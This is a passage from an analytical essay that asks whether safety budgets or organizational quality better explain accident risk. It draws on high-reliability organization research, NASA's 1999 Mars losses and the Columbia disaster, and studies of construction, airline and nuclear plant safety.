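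The organizations rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Planes in the air had to divert to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

Later researchers saw similar behavior at the organization that runs California's electricity grid. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, describe how it coped when the state's electricity market broke down in 2000 and 2001. Operators normally arrange almost all the supply in advance. On some days in the crisis, they expected demand of 42,000 megawatts but had arranged only 32,000 by morning.

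The organization suspended much of its hierarchy. Analysts and planners moved into the control room and adapted their planning models to give operators immediate advice. Operators illegally telephoned power companies off the record and persuaded them to supply more electricity by explaining how close the grid was to collapse. Blackouts were no worse overall than in previous years, which the operators attributed partly to luck.

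### The five principles

The early Berkeley work mostly listed features of reliable organizations. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, asked what people in them do from moment to moment, and called the answer "collective mindfulness". Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later popularized it as five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat small errors as signs that something bigger may be wrong.
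- **Reluctance to simplify:** they consider several explanations for a problem before settling on one.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they pay attention to what is really happening, even when it differs from the plan.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they prepare to contain and recover from problems that nobody predicted.
- **Deference to expertise:** in an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

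### What high reliability costs

Most of these practices use up time, staff or capacity. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision, but this limits how many aircraft can fly. California's grid operator had to hold 7 percent of its generating capacity in reserve, or about 2,800 megawatts when demand was 40,000 megawatts. During the crisis, the reserve fell to 1.5 percent or less 38 times.

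According to the grid operator's director of operations, the crisis led to burnout and divorces among staff, and the organization later faced a court case over excessive overtime. Boin and van Eeten complain that admirers of resilient organizations rarely discuss costs, even though slack and duplicate checks are obviously expensive.

La Porte acknowledges a trade-off between production and safety. A space shuttle that never launches is safe but fails in its mission. In his chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), a section of a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight, he argues that a high-reliability organization must pursue both equally.

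Budget cuts can also damage safety practices. At one plant with a strong reputation for safety, a large reduction in resources led staff to prepare less for unusual events and rely more on fixing problems afterwards.

All of this supports the idea that safety costs money, at least in the broad sense that includes diverted aircraft and aborted landings.

But money alone doesn't explain why the sailor reported the lost tool. Imagine two ships that each lose 100 tools a year and search the deck whenever somebody reports a loss. On the first ship, the captain praises people who report their mistakes, and they report 90 of the losses. On the second, the captain punishes them, and they report only 30. If every search succeeds, 10 tools stay on the first ship's deck and 70 on the second's. The second ship also spends only a third as much on searches, so it might look more efficient to someone who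 compared only spending.

The ships differ in *organizational quality*, meaning how well an organization turns resources into safe behavior through authority, feedback, skill and independent review. The high-reliability studies suggest that this quality matters a great deal, which counts against the claim that the same spending gives the same risk in any organization. However, the studies don't measure how much it matters.

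### Whether NASA could have become one

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators judged NASA against the standard of a high-reliability organization and concluded that it fell short. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, replied that the investigators had misread the research. They argued that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been a high-reliability organization and never could be, and proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

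There is good reason to think they were right, because the Berkeley group studied organizations that used stable technology and understood it almost completely, while the shuttle was still experimental. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *NASA Cultures* that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Engineers could hardly stop flying after every surprise, so they had to decide which ones were acceptable.

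NASA had many of the recommended features, including excellent engineers and elaborate safety reviews. Boin and van Eeten argue that a serious weakness of these reviews was that they could not deal with a respected engineer's doubts unless data supported them. The night before Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets suspected that cold weather would stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Their presentation contained conflicting data, and NASA's engineers found the argument poor. The company eventually agreed to the launch, although its engineers were still worried. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

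Vaughan blames the shuttle disasters partly on a lack of money. The White House and Congress gave NASA too little for its ambitious goals, which pressured managers to keep to the schedule. A larger budget might have helped, but it would not have changed the rule that an engineer needed hard data to stop a launch.

Boin and van Eeten warn against generalizing from the success of California's grid operator, which improvised, and the failure of NASA, which followed its procedures, because the two organizations faced such different dangers. The grid operators could also see within minutes whether an improvised solution had worked, while NASA's managers had no such feedback before a launch.

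### Objections to the theory

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that researchers chose to study high-reliability organizations because they had good safety records. This makes it hard to tell which of their practices prevented accidents. Suppose that half of 200 plants hold a safety meeting every morning, that the meetings achieve nothing, and that every plant has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident over ten years. About 180 plants will have no accident, and about 90 of those will hold meetings. A researcher who visited only the accident-free plants would find many that held daily safety meetings, and would have to visit the other 20 to learn that about half of them did too.

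A defender of the theory can answer that the Berkeley studies were meant to show that some organizations can manage dangerous technology well, not to measure the effect of each practice. A few successful cases would be enough for the first purpose. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that such organizations cannot exist, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to know which practices to copy.

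Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the cases refute Perrow, because the organizations were less tightly coupled than the researchers assumed. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors. The Berkeley researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when officers could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war, the same crew might have to launch aircraft in conditions they would normally avoid.

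Local authority can also be less useful outside aircraft carriers. A sailor who aborts a carrier landing almost always makes the situation safer, because there is little other traffic nearby. But a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and this has led to near misses. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so the airport has to prevent the danger by changing its procedures or its runways.

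Another problem with the theory, reflected in its name, is that reliability is not the same as safety. Leveson describes a hospital where a nurse reliably followed the usual routine before surgery and so left out a drug that a new type of operation required. Nobody had told the nurse about the change, and everyone assumed somebody else was giving the drug. This happened three times before investigators worked out why.

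This is a strong objection to any program that focuses on making staff more consistent. It is less convincing against Weick and Sutcliffe, who advise people to look for ways the usual routine might be wrong.

Leveson goes further and says that organizations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. Her examples are the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. If she is right, adopting the principles does not guarantee safety. But we cannot tell from two disasters whether the principles make accidents more or less likely. The companies may also have adopted the language of high reliability without changing how people behaved.

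La Porte never suggested that other organizations could easily copy the ones he studied. He titled a 1996 article *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*. When he listed the necessary conditions for NASA, he asked readers how often they had seen those conditions in any organization they knew. He also thought that outside watchdogs, such as congressional committees and investigating boards, helped sustain these organizations. Sending managers on a course about the five principles does not give a company that outside pressure.

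### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer a better test, because many have tried to adopt these ideas and they can count infections and injuries. Leveson says high-reliability theory is popular in healthcare, especially with government agencies, but patient safety has improved slowly since a famous 1999 report on medical errors. That is weak evidence against the theory, since nobody knows how many patients would have been harmed without it.

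*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes the Michigan project that produced the most impressive results. A catheter in a large vein can let bacteria into a patient's blood. Staff in 103 intensive care units used a short checklist that included washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. If a doctor skipped a step, a nurse could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. The units also received regular reports on their infection rates.

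The project didn't test the whole theory, but the nurses' authority and the regular feedback closely resemble what the Berkeley group saw. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, a drop of 82 percent. Soap and disinfectant are cheap, so better organization seems to have achieved far more here than a large budget would have.

However, the project had no control group. England then introduced a similar program to groups of hospitals at different times. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) report in *Matching Michigan* that the infection rate in adult units fell 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days. But the decline did not speed up after staff received the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that it was probably part of a wider fall in hospital infections already under way. Some of the improvement in Michigan may have had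 the same cause.

The English result shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. It doesn't show that checklists or nurses' authority are useless, because hospitals may have been adopting similar practices before the program reached them. Leveson also cites a 2014 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which credited significant improvements in safety to wider changes in healthcare, such as better sharing of information and different ways of paying hospitals. Money's part in those improvements depended on what hospitals were paid for.

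## What failed in NASA's faster, better, cheaper missions

In the 1990s, NASA set out to fly more space missions for less money. In 1999, it lost four spacecraft at Mars in just over ten weeks. Investigators examined both the budgets and the organizations that spent them, which makes it possible to compare the effects of money and organization. Nobody was hurt, but the losses were accidents in Leveson's sense.

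### The policy

Daniel Goldin became NASA's administrator in 1992. About two months later, he asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" He used "safety" to mean the success of the missions.

NASA never settled on a definition of "faster, better, cheaper." The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a panel chaired by Thomas Young that reviewed the Mars failures for NASA, had to write its own. Under that definition, NASA would build smaller spacecraft, launch them more often, cut unproductive work and use new technology. It would accept extra risk when the scientific return justified it, but would keep proven practices such as thorough testing and independent reviews. Since nobody had written this down at the time, each project manager decided which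 risks were acceptable.

The "faster, better, cheaper" policy accepted that some missions would fail. Suppose $1 billion buys either one large mission that is certain to succeed or ten small ones that each have a 30 percent chance of failing. The small missions produce seven successes on average, so they are the better purchase if each success is worth more than a seventh of the large mission. A lost spacecraft therefore does not prove that the policy was wrong. But this reasoning works only if NASA can recover from repeated losses, so it does not apply to the catastrophes in the AI race models.

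### The units error on Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather. The orbiter's solar panel was on one side, so the pressure of sunlight slowly twisted the spacecraft. Flywheels absorbed the twist, and small thrusters fired from time to time to let the flywheels slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators at JPL had to allow for it.

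Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied the ground software that calculated the size of each push. The specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software used pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators allowed for less than a quarter of each push.

The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) explains how the error survived a nine-month flight. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the software's files because of formatting errors. They began using the files in April 1999 and within about a week could see that something was wrong. The cause was hard to find because radio tracking measures movement towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers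 had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the twisting force on it, and had not told the navigators.

The spacecraft calculated each push itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. In Leveson's terms, their process model was wrong even though they were already receiving feedback that could have corrected it. JPL also had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, but the team relied on e-mail instead, and nobody made sure the discrepancies were resolved.

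On 15 September 1999, the operations team adjusted Mars Climate Orbiter's course so that it would pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. An hour before arrival, the estimate was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive as low as 80 kilometres, but a later reconstruction put its real altitude at 57. The team had discussed one more course correction but had never prepared the procedure for it. The spacecraft entered the atmosphere on 23 September, and NASA never regained contact.

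### The false touchdown on Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its designers gave it no way to send data during the descent, so nobody knows for certain why it failed. John Casani, who chaired JPL's investigation, described the most likely sequence of events in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000). He explained that each of the three legs had a sensor that signaled the software when the lander had touched the ground.

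1. The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute. This movement almost certainly caused at least one sensor to send a false touchdown signal.
2. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings. Most of the false signals in later tests lasted long enough.
3. The software was supposed to ignore signals from before the last 40 metres of the descent. Because of a programming mistake, it stored the false signal instead.
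4. At 40 metres, the software used the stored signal and shut down the engines.

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

Lockheed Martin tested the legs at full scale before launch. Because of a design error, the sensors were wired incorrectly during the test and produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When they later tested a similar lander, the sensors gave false signals in four of five tests, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that the false signals were a known behavior of the sensors. But neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software could handle them.

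After the loss of the orbiter, JPL assigned more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) notes that they listed a premature touchdown signal as one of the dangers. But the experts accepted Lockheed Martin's incorrect description of the software and its testing. JPL greatly increased its safety effort and identified the right danger, but did not reduce the risk.

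Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander and were meant to bury themselves in the Martian soil. NASA never heard from them either. To save time and money, managers had cancelled a test in which a complete probe would hit the ground at high speed. Investigators could not determine why they failed, but the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team concluded that the probes had not been ready to launch.

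### What the missions cost

NASA managed the orbiter and the lander as a single project, Mars '98. The team compared the project's cost, in 1999 dollars, with those of two earlier successes.

| Project | What NASA built | Approximate development cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | One orbiter | $250 million, including the value of equipment developed for an earlier mission | Succeeded |
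| Mars Pathfinder | One lander and a small rover | $200 million | Succeeded |
| Mars '98 | One orbiter and one lander | $190 million | Both lost |

Mars '98 also carried about three times as much science as Pathfinder. The team concluded that the project had been underfunded by at least 30 percent. That is a gap of about $57 million if the project needed 30 percent more than it received, or about $81 million if it received 30 percent less than it needed. Hindsight may have influenced this judgment, but anyone could have seen in advance that NASA was trying to build two spacecraft for the price of one.

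According to the JPL Special Review Board, the shortage led much of Lockheed Martin's development staff to work 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people to work 80. It also left many important technical areas with only one person, so no close colleague could check that person's work. JPL's own lander team had about ten people.

The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team also explained why a tight budget was so dangerous for this kind of mission. Four things were fixed:

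- the launch date, because opportunities to fly to Mars last about a month and come about 26 months apart
- the rocket, which limited the spacecraft's weight
- the scientific instruments, which NASA had chosen through a competition
- the cost.

With these four fixed, only margins and risk could vary. A *margin* is spare time, money, weight or performance that a project holds back to absorb problems. Once a project has used up its margins, it can deal with a new problem only by accepting more risk, for example by skipping a test.

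For example, suppose two projects each have a budget of $200 million. The first plans $160 million of work, leaving a margin of $40 million, and the second plans $195 million, leaving $5 million. Each then runs into unexpected problems that cost $30 million to solve. The first can pay for them and still has $10 million left. The second is $25 million short, so it has to cut tests, reviews or staff. In this argument, safety effort corresponds to the margin, and the total budget is a poor measure of that margin.

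A project can also create margin by attempting less. Deep Space 1, a mission to test new technology, also lacked adequate margins. But it was not tied to a particular planet's launch window, so its managers delayed the launch by several months and dropped some requirements, and the mission succeeded.

### Managers, responsibility and headquarters

Under the new policy, JPL went from running between one and four projects at a time to running between 10 and 15 in three years. Experienced managers were retiring during the same period, so JPL gave many projects to competent but inexperienced people. The team found that senior managers could make up for this inexperience by becoming closely involved, but they did so on only some projects.

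| Mission | Project manager | Margins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Experienced | Adequate | Succeeded |
| Mars Pathfinder | Experienced | Adequate | Succeeded |
| Deep Space 1 | Inexperienced, but supported by senior managers | Inadequate until managers delayed the launch and dropped requirements | Succeeded |
| Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander | Inexperienced, with too little support | Inadequate | Failed |
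| Deep Space 2 | Inexperienced, with too little support | Inadequate | Failed |

This comparison cannot separate the effects of money and management. The missions with adequate margins also had strong management, and the missions that failed lacked both. Deep Space 1 began with thin margins and an inexperienced manager but received help with both.

JPL also split responsibility for each Mars '98 spacecraft. One manager was in charge until launch, and then a separate organization took over. The navigators who guided the orbiter joined shortly before launch, so they had missed the design reviews and ground software testing. When the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. One person replied that the flight operations manager was acting as mission manager but did not officially have the job.

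Poor communication helps explain why the budget stayed so low. NASA headquarters gave JPL objectives and limits, which JPL's managers understood as orders. They believed headquarters would not allow any cost increase. They also wanted to please their customer, so they promoted the project instead of frankly describing its risks. Headquarters took this to mean JPL agreed with the plan. Lockheed Martin had contributed to the low budget with an aggressive bid, and its senior managers never formally warned NASA about the risks either.

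The project made less use of JPL's specialists to save money. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board acknowledged that the program had accepted large cuts in money and staff, but considered its lack of discipline in developing, checking and operating the spacecraft more important. The board still recommended that a project without enough money obtain more or consider cancelling the mission.

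### The dispute over cost and complexity

In May 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, presented a study of more than 40 missions launched in the 1990s. He ranked the spacecraft on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged the ranks to give each one a complexity score, c, between 0 and 1. The curve that best fitted the cost of a spacecraft, in millions of 1997 dollars, was

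cost = 2.23e^(3.92c).

On this curve, the average spacecraft with a complexity of 0.5 cost about $16 million, while one with a complexity of 0.9 cost about $76 million. Bearden found that complex missions were more likely to fail. He proposed using this curve, and a similar one for development time, to identify missions that were too cheap or too rushed for their complexity.

These conclusions did not match the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which had run successful low-cost missions. Smart, Fryer and Born repeated the analysis with Goddard's data in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*. Only half of the failed missions had a cost or schedule below the average for their complexity. About half of all missions should fall below an average, so we would expect roughly this result if a low budget made no difference. With so few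 failures, though, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

Smart and colleagues also found that small changes in the data changed the results a lot. Half of the missions in Bearden's study did not belong to NASA, and some were small satellites designed to work for only hours or days. In an approximate version of Bearden's model, complexity explained 78 percent of the variation in cost, but only 51 percent without the non-NASA missions. Combining two different groups can make a relationship look stronger than it is. If small satellites are all cheap and simple, and large ones are all expensive and complex, cost and complexity will be closely correlated overall, even if they are unrelated within each group.

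Several inexpensive missions also did well. In Goddard's data, the Lunar Prospector spacecraft, which mapped the Moon, cost $34 million. The NEAR spacecraft, which orbited an asteroid, had the same complexity as Mars Climate Orbiter (0.89) but cost $67 million rather than $78 million. The average cost for that complexity on Bearden's curve is about $74 million, so Mars Climate Orbiter would not have looked underfunded.

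The complexity score is a crude measure of difficulty. It rates Mars Polar Lander as simpler than the orbiter, although landing on Mars is surely harder than orbiting it. The data also give the two Mars '98 spacecraft exactly the same cost, which suggests that someone divided the project's budget in half.

Goddard's analysts still treated cost as relevant. Their own model used it, along with schedule and factors such as the maturity of the technology, to estimate the probability of success for more than 50 NASA missions. Only one of the missions with estimates of 80 percent or higher failed, compared with five of the 13 with lower estimates. But the model had six predictors and was fitted to data with only six failures, so chance could account for some of its apparent accuracy.

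*Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008) gives evidence about the other constraint, the fixed launch date, by comparing ten planetary missions with 56 Earth-orbiting missions. The Earth-orbiting missions took an average of 38 percent longer to develop than planned, and 84 percent fully succeeded. The planetary missions took only 4 percent longer, and 30 percent fully succeeded. This fits the argument about margins, since a project that can postpone its launch has time to correct problems. But planetary missions are also more difficult, so the launch date probably explains only part of the difference.

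### Rovers with little time and plenty of money

NASA's next landers were the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, launched in 2003. They had a complexity score of 0.81, and NASA developed them in less than three years. Before they landed, The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reported that successful missions of such complexity had usually taken 80 to 90 months to develop. On a chart of complexity against development time, the rovers were close to a group of failed missions. Bearden nevertheless thought NASA had given them enough money.

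According to Bitten, staff on the Mars Exploration Rover project worked in two or three shifts a day and built extra equipment for testing. The cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and operated for years, although NASA had planned for only 90 days.

The rovers had a fixed launch date and demanding requirements, as Mars '98 did, but NASA allowed their cost to rise. Their success is good evidence that money can reduce risk when people spend it on the right things. But this was only one project, and it had advantages besides money, since the engineers reused earlier designs and NASA had received the reports on the 1999 failures three years before the launch.

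### Columbia

The space shuttle went through the same decade of cost-cutting as the small, cheap missions, though it was not one of them. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that the shuttle program's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA had repeatedly taken money from the program to cover overspending on the International Space Station. It had also reduced the workforce and given contractors some of the responsibility for overseeing safety.

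The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also found that budget cuts had left the safety staff without enough resources, personnel, independence or authority. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board found that safety staff often accepted serious risks without analysing them, even when they had the tools to do so.

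A larger budget could have paid for more safety staff, but it would not necessarily have given them more authority. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each spaceflight center kept its own safety organization.

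The shuttle's history is also relevant to the claim that safety lasts once it has been bought. A White House advisory committee estimated that recovering from Challenger cost the United States $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. NASA redesigned the faulty booster joints, and they did not cause another disaster, but the improvements in the organization did not last as well. The board found that by 2003 people were again too relaxed about unexpected problems and under pressure to keep to the schedule, and the safety staff had again become largely silent.

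### Low-cost missions since the 1990s

NASA is considering a similar policy again. According to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, January 2026* (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman would rather have ten $100 million missions, a few of which fail, than one late mission that costs over $1 billion. Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier used 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023 to examine how cheap missions had performed. Universe Today's *Why NASA's Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science* reports how many missions in each price range produced no science.

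| Total cost of mission | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | 9 |
| $100 million to $450 million | 6 |
| More than $450 million | 0 |

The middle group also had many more successes than the cheapest one, so its failure rate was lower. By January 2026, every planetary mission under $100 million had failed except ESCAPADE, a pair of probes still on its way to Mars. Lunar Prospector presumably belongs in a higher price range because the study counts each mission's total cost, not just the cost of the spacecraft.

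Expensive missions are usually more ambitious, which should make them more likely to fail. None of them failed, which is strong evidence that something about an expensive mission reduces risk. That could be the money itself or the way NASA manages its most valuable projects. NASA tests its highest-priority missions exhaustively and accepts more risk on cheap ones. Koeppel's *Lower-cost space missions like NASA's ESCAPADE are starting to deliver exciting science* describes a program that has selected five small planetary missions. Three failed after launch because of equipment problems that tighter management might have caught.

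### What more money could have changed

At a congressional hearing in April 2000, committee chairman James Sensenbrenner said more money or staff alone would not solve NASA's management problems. According to AIP's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000), Young and Casani both defended the faster, better, cheaper policy, as long as NASA applied it properly. Young said the real problem was that nobody had discovered the mistake, not that somebody had made it.

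Sensenbrenner was probably right, but that does not make budgets irrelevant. With more money, Mars '98 could have employed a second engineer in each important area, trained a larger navigation team and repeated the leg test. However, money alone would not have ensured that the navigators knew about the data the spacecraft was already sending, or that JPL's managers told headquarters they needed a larger budget.

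Budget cuts may also do more damage in a badly run organization. Suppose a project has two protections against fatal mistakes, the testing and staff that its budget pays for and the readiness of its people to report and pursue problems. In a well-run project, each misses 20 percent of mistakes, so if they work independently, 4 percent get past both. If a budget cut makes the first protection miss 50 percent, 10 percent get past both. In a badly run project, where people fail to pursue half of the problems, the same cut raises the share that gets past both from 10 to 25 percent. The cut therefore lets through an extra 15 percent of mistakes in the badly run project, compared with an extra 6 percent in the well-run one.

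## Whether safety spending predicts accidents in other industries

NASA's spacecraft losses are too few to show how much a budget's effect depends on the organization that spends it. Construction firms, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have many more accidents and failures, and researchers have asked whether organizations that spend more on safety, or have more money to spend, have fewer.

To test the claim that the same spending gives the same risk in any organization, a researcher needs data on what each organization spends, how many accidents it has and how well it is run. Studies of building projects come closest to having all three.

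### Building projects

In *Safety Investment and Safety Performance of Building Projects in Singapore*, Feng and Teo collected data on 21 completed projects. They measured safety spending as a percentage of contract value, including safety staff, training, protective equipment and time spent in safety meetings. They measured safety by the number of working days lost to accidents per million hours worked.

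Projects that spent more on safety lost fewer days, but the correlation was only −0.34. If spending made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about 13 percent of samples this small. Earlier research had not found a clear effect either. According to Feng and Teo, a Hong Kong study found only a weak correlation, and an American study of 11 years of data found that safety was unrelated to funding for safety programs or even got worse as funding rose.

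One reason is that contractors spend more where the work is more dangerous. Suppose a low-rise project spends 1 percent of its contract on safety and has 4 accidents. A high-rise project would have 12 accidents if it also spent 1 percent, but it spends 3 percent and has 6. The extra spending halved its accidents, yet someone comparing the two projects would see three times the spending rate and 50 percent more accidents.

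To allow for this, Feng and Teo asked three managers or safety staff from each project to rate how dangerous its work was. When they held these ratings constant, the correlation between spending and lost days strengthened to −0.54. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

They then fitted separate curves to ten low-hazard and nine high-hazard projects. On these curves, a low-hazard project has to spend about 0.9 percent of its contract on safety to keep its losses to 100 days per million hours, and a high-hazard project has to spend about 2.5 percent. Feng and Teo concluded that spending has a stronger effect on dangerous projects because of how closely the projects fit each curve. But on both curves, an extra percentage point of spending cuts lost days by about 95 percent. An effect that large is hard to believe, and nine or ten projects are too few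 to establish it. The staff also rated the danger after the projects had finished, so an accident may have made the work seem more dangerous.

Danger depends mostly on the work, not on the organization doing it, so Yingbin Feng's larger study, *Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects* (2013), added *safety culture*, the attitudes and habits people in an organization have about safety. Across 47 projects, basic safety spending prevented more accidents where the safety culture was stronger and the work more dangerous. Where both were low, it may not have prevented accidents at all. This may be because workers who feel protected take more risks, as Sagan feared nuclear states would.

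This is direct evidence that the same spending can produce different results in different organizations. But 47 projects is a small sample for separating the effects of money, culture and danger, and people may rate a project's safety culture highly because it has had few accidents.

A follow-up paper, *Exploring the interactive effects of safety investments*, found that voluntary safety spending reduced accidents by improving safety culture. If so, an economist can count culture among the things that money buys, as in the reduced-form defence. But culture may also determine how much good the money does, in which case an outsider has to measure it separately.

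Whole industries can also spend more on safety without obvious results. Lu, Cheung and colleagues (2016) report that Hong Kong's construction industry increased its safety investment by 300 percent over two decades, yet its accident rate stopped falling for about ten years. The extra money may still have helped, since the rate might have risen without it.

### Safe design is missing from the accounts

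Recorded safety spending usually leaves out the cost of safe design. Suppose one contractor puts temporary guardrails around a flat roof, buys harnesses and trains everyone to use them. Another works from a design that has a chest-high wall around the roof, and builds the wall first. The wall protects the roofers and, years later, the people who repair the roof. But its cost counts as ordinary construction, so the second contractor appears to spend less on safety.

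Holding danger constant makes this problem worse. Feng and Teo's danger rating covers roof work, scaffolding and nine other kinds of hazardous work, so a design that makes the roof safer can lower the rating. The second contractor then counts as having had an easier job, and the design gets no credit. Leveson considers early design decisions the most important for safety, so these studies probably miss much of the safety work she values most.

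Safety accounts can also include spending that accidents cause. One classification that Feng and Teo review includes prevention costs that rise with the number and severity of accidents, such as the cost of specialists' time investigating them. A site with many accidents will record more of this spending even if its managers are careless.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money. Good data on maintenance, training and equipment quality did not exist, so she used profits instead. For 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, she compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin.

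Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This difference could be due to chance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. Consistently better managers at some airlines can't explain that result, but a change of managers could, if it improved both profits and safety.

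The effect depended on airline size. The table shows the effect of a margin one percentage point higher, with ranges from different versions of Rose's analysis. Incidents are hazardous events that fall short of an accident, and her data on them cover only 1981 to 1986.

| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| Medium | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 1.9 to 2.7% fewer |
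| Large | No clear effect | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. If closer FAA oversight is the reason, the effect of a bad year on safety depends partly on the regulator.

The incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures, because airlines have some choice about what to report and careful airlines may report more. Rose estimated that international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably because many incidents on international flights went unreported.

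*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) also found an inverse relationship between profits and accidents, using more years of data from after the industry's 1978 deregulation. But according to Brigham Young University, its professor Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and found that the risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that the airline's results differed from the target in either direction.

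Madsen's explanation is that people take risks, often without realizing it, to meet a goal that is within reach. If he is right, an airline doing badly can be safer than one doing fairly well, so how much money an airline has is a poor guide to its risk. But nobody observed those decisions directly, and an airline's recent results only roughly indicate what its managers were aiming for.

Airlines also spend money on safety because they have had accidents. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, after a crash that destroyed an aircraft, airlines with above-average safety records increased their sales of aircraft by 55 percent if their profits were low and by 29 percent if their profits were high. They were often replacing a model they no longer trusted. A researcher who compared spending on new aircraft with crashes in the same year could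 easily mistake the new aircraft for a cause of the crashes.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

In the late 1990s, American utilities began selling nuclear reactors to independent power companies, and about half of the country's commercial reactors eventually changed hands. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

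Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which might have been expected to increase accidents.

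Hausman thinks incentives explain the improvement in safety. A running reactor was very profitable for its new owner, and a safety problem could shut it down for months. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose. She suggests that the new owners therefore improved management and maintenance. On this account, the improvement in safety did not come from a larger safety budget.

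The improvement may be smaller than Hausman believed. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) reexamined emergency shutdowns after correcting several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. The estimated effect of the sales shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that the new owners did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

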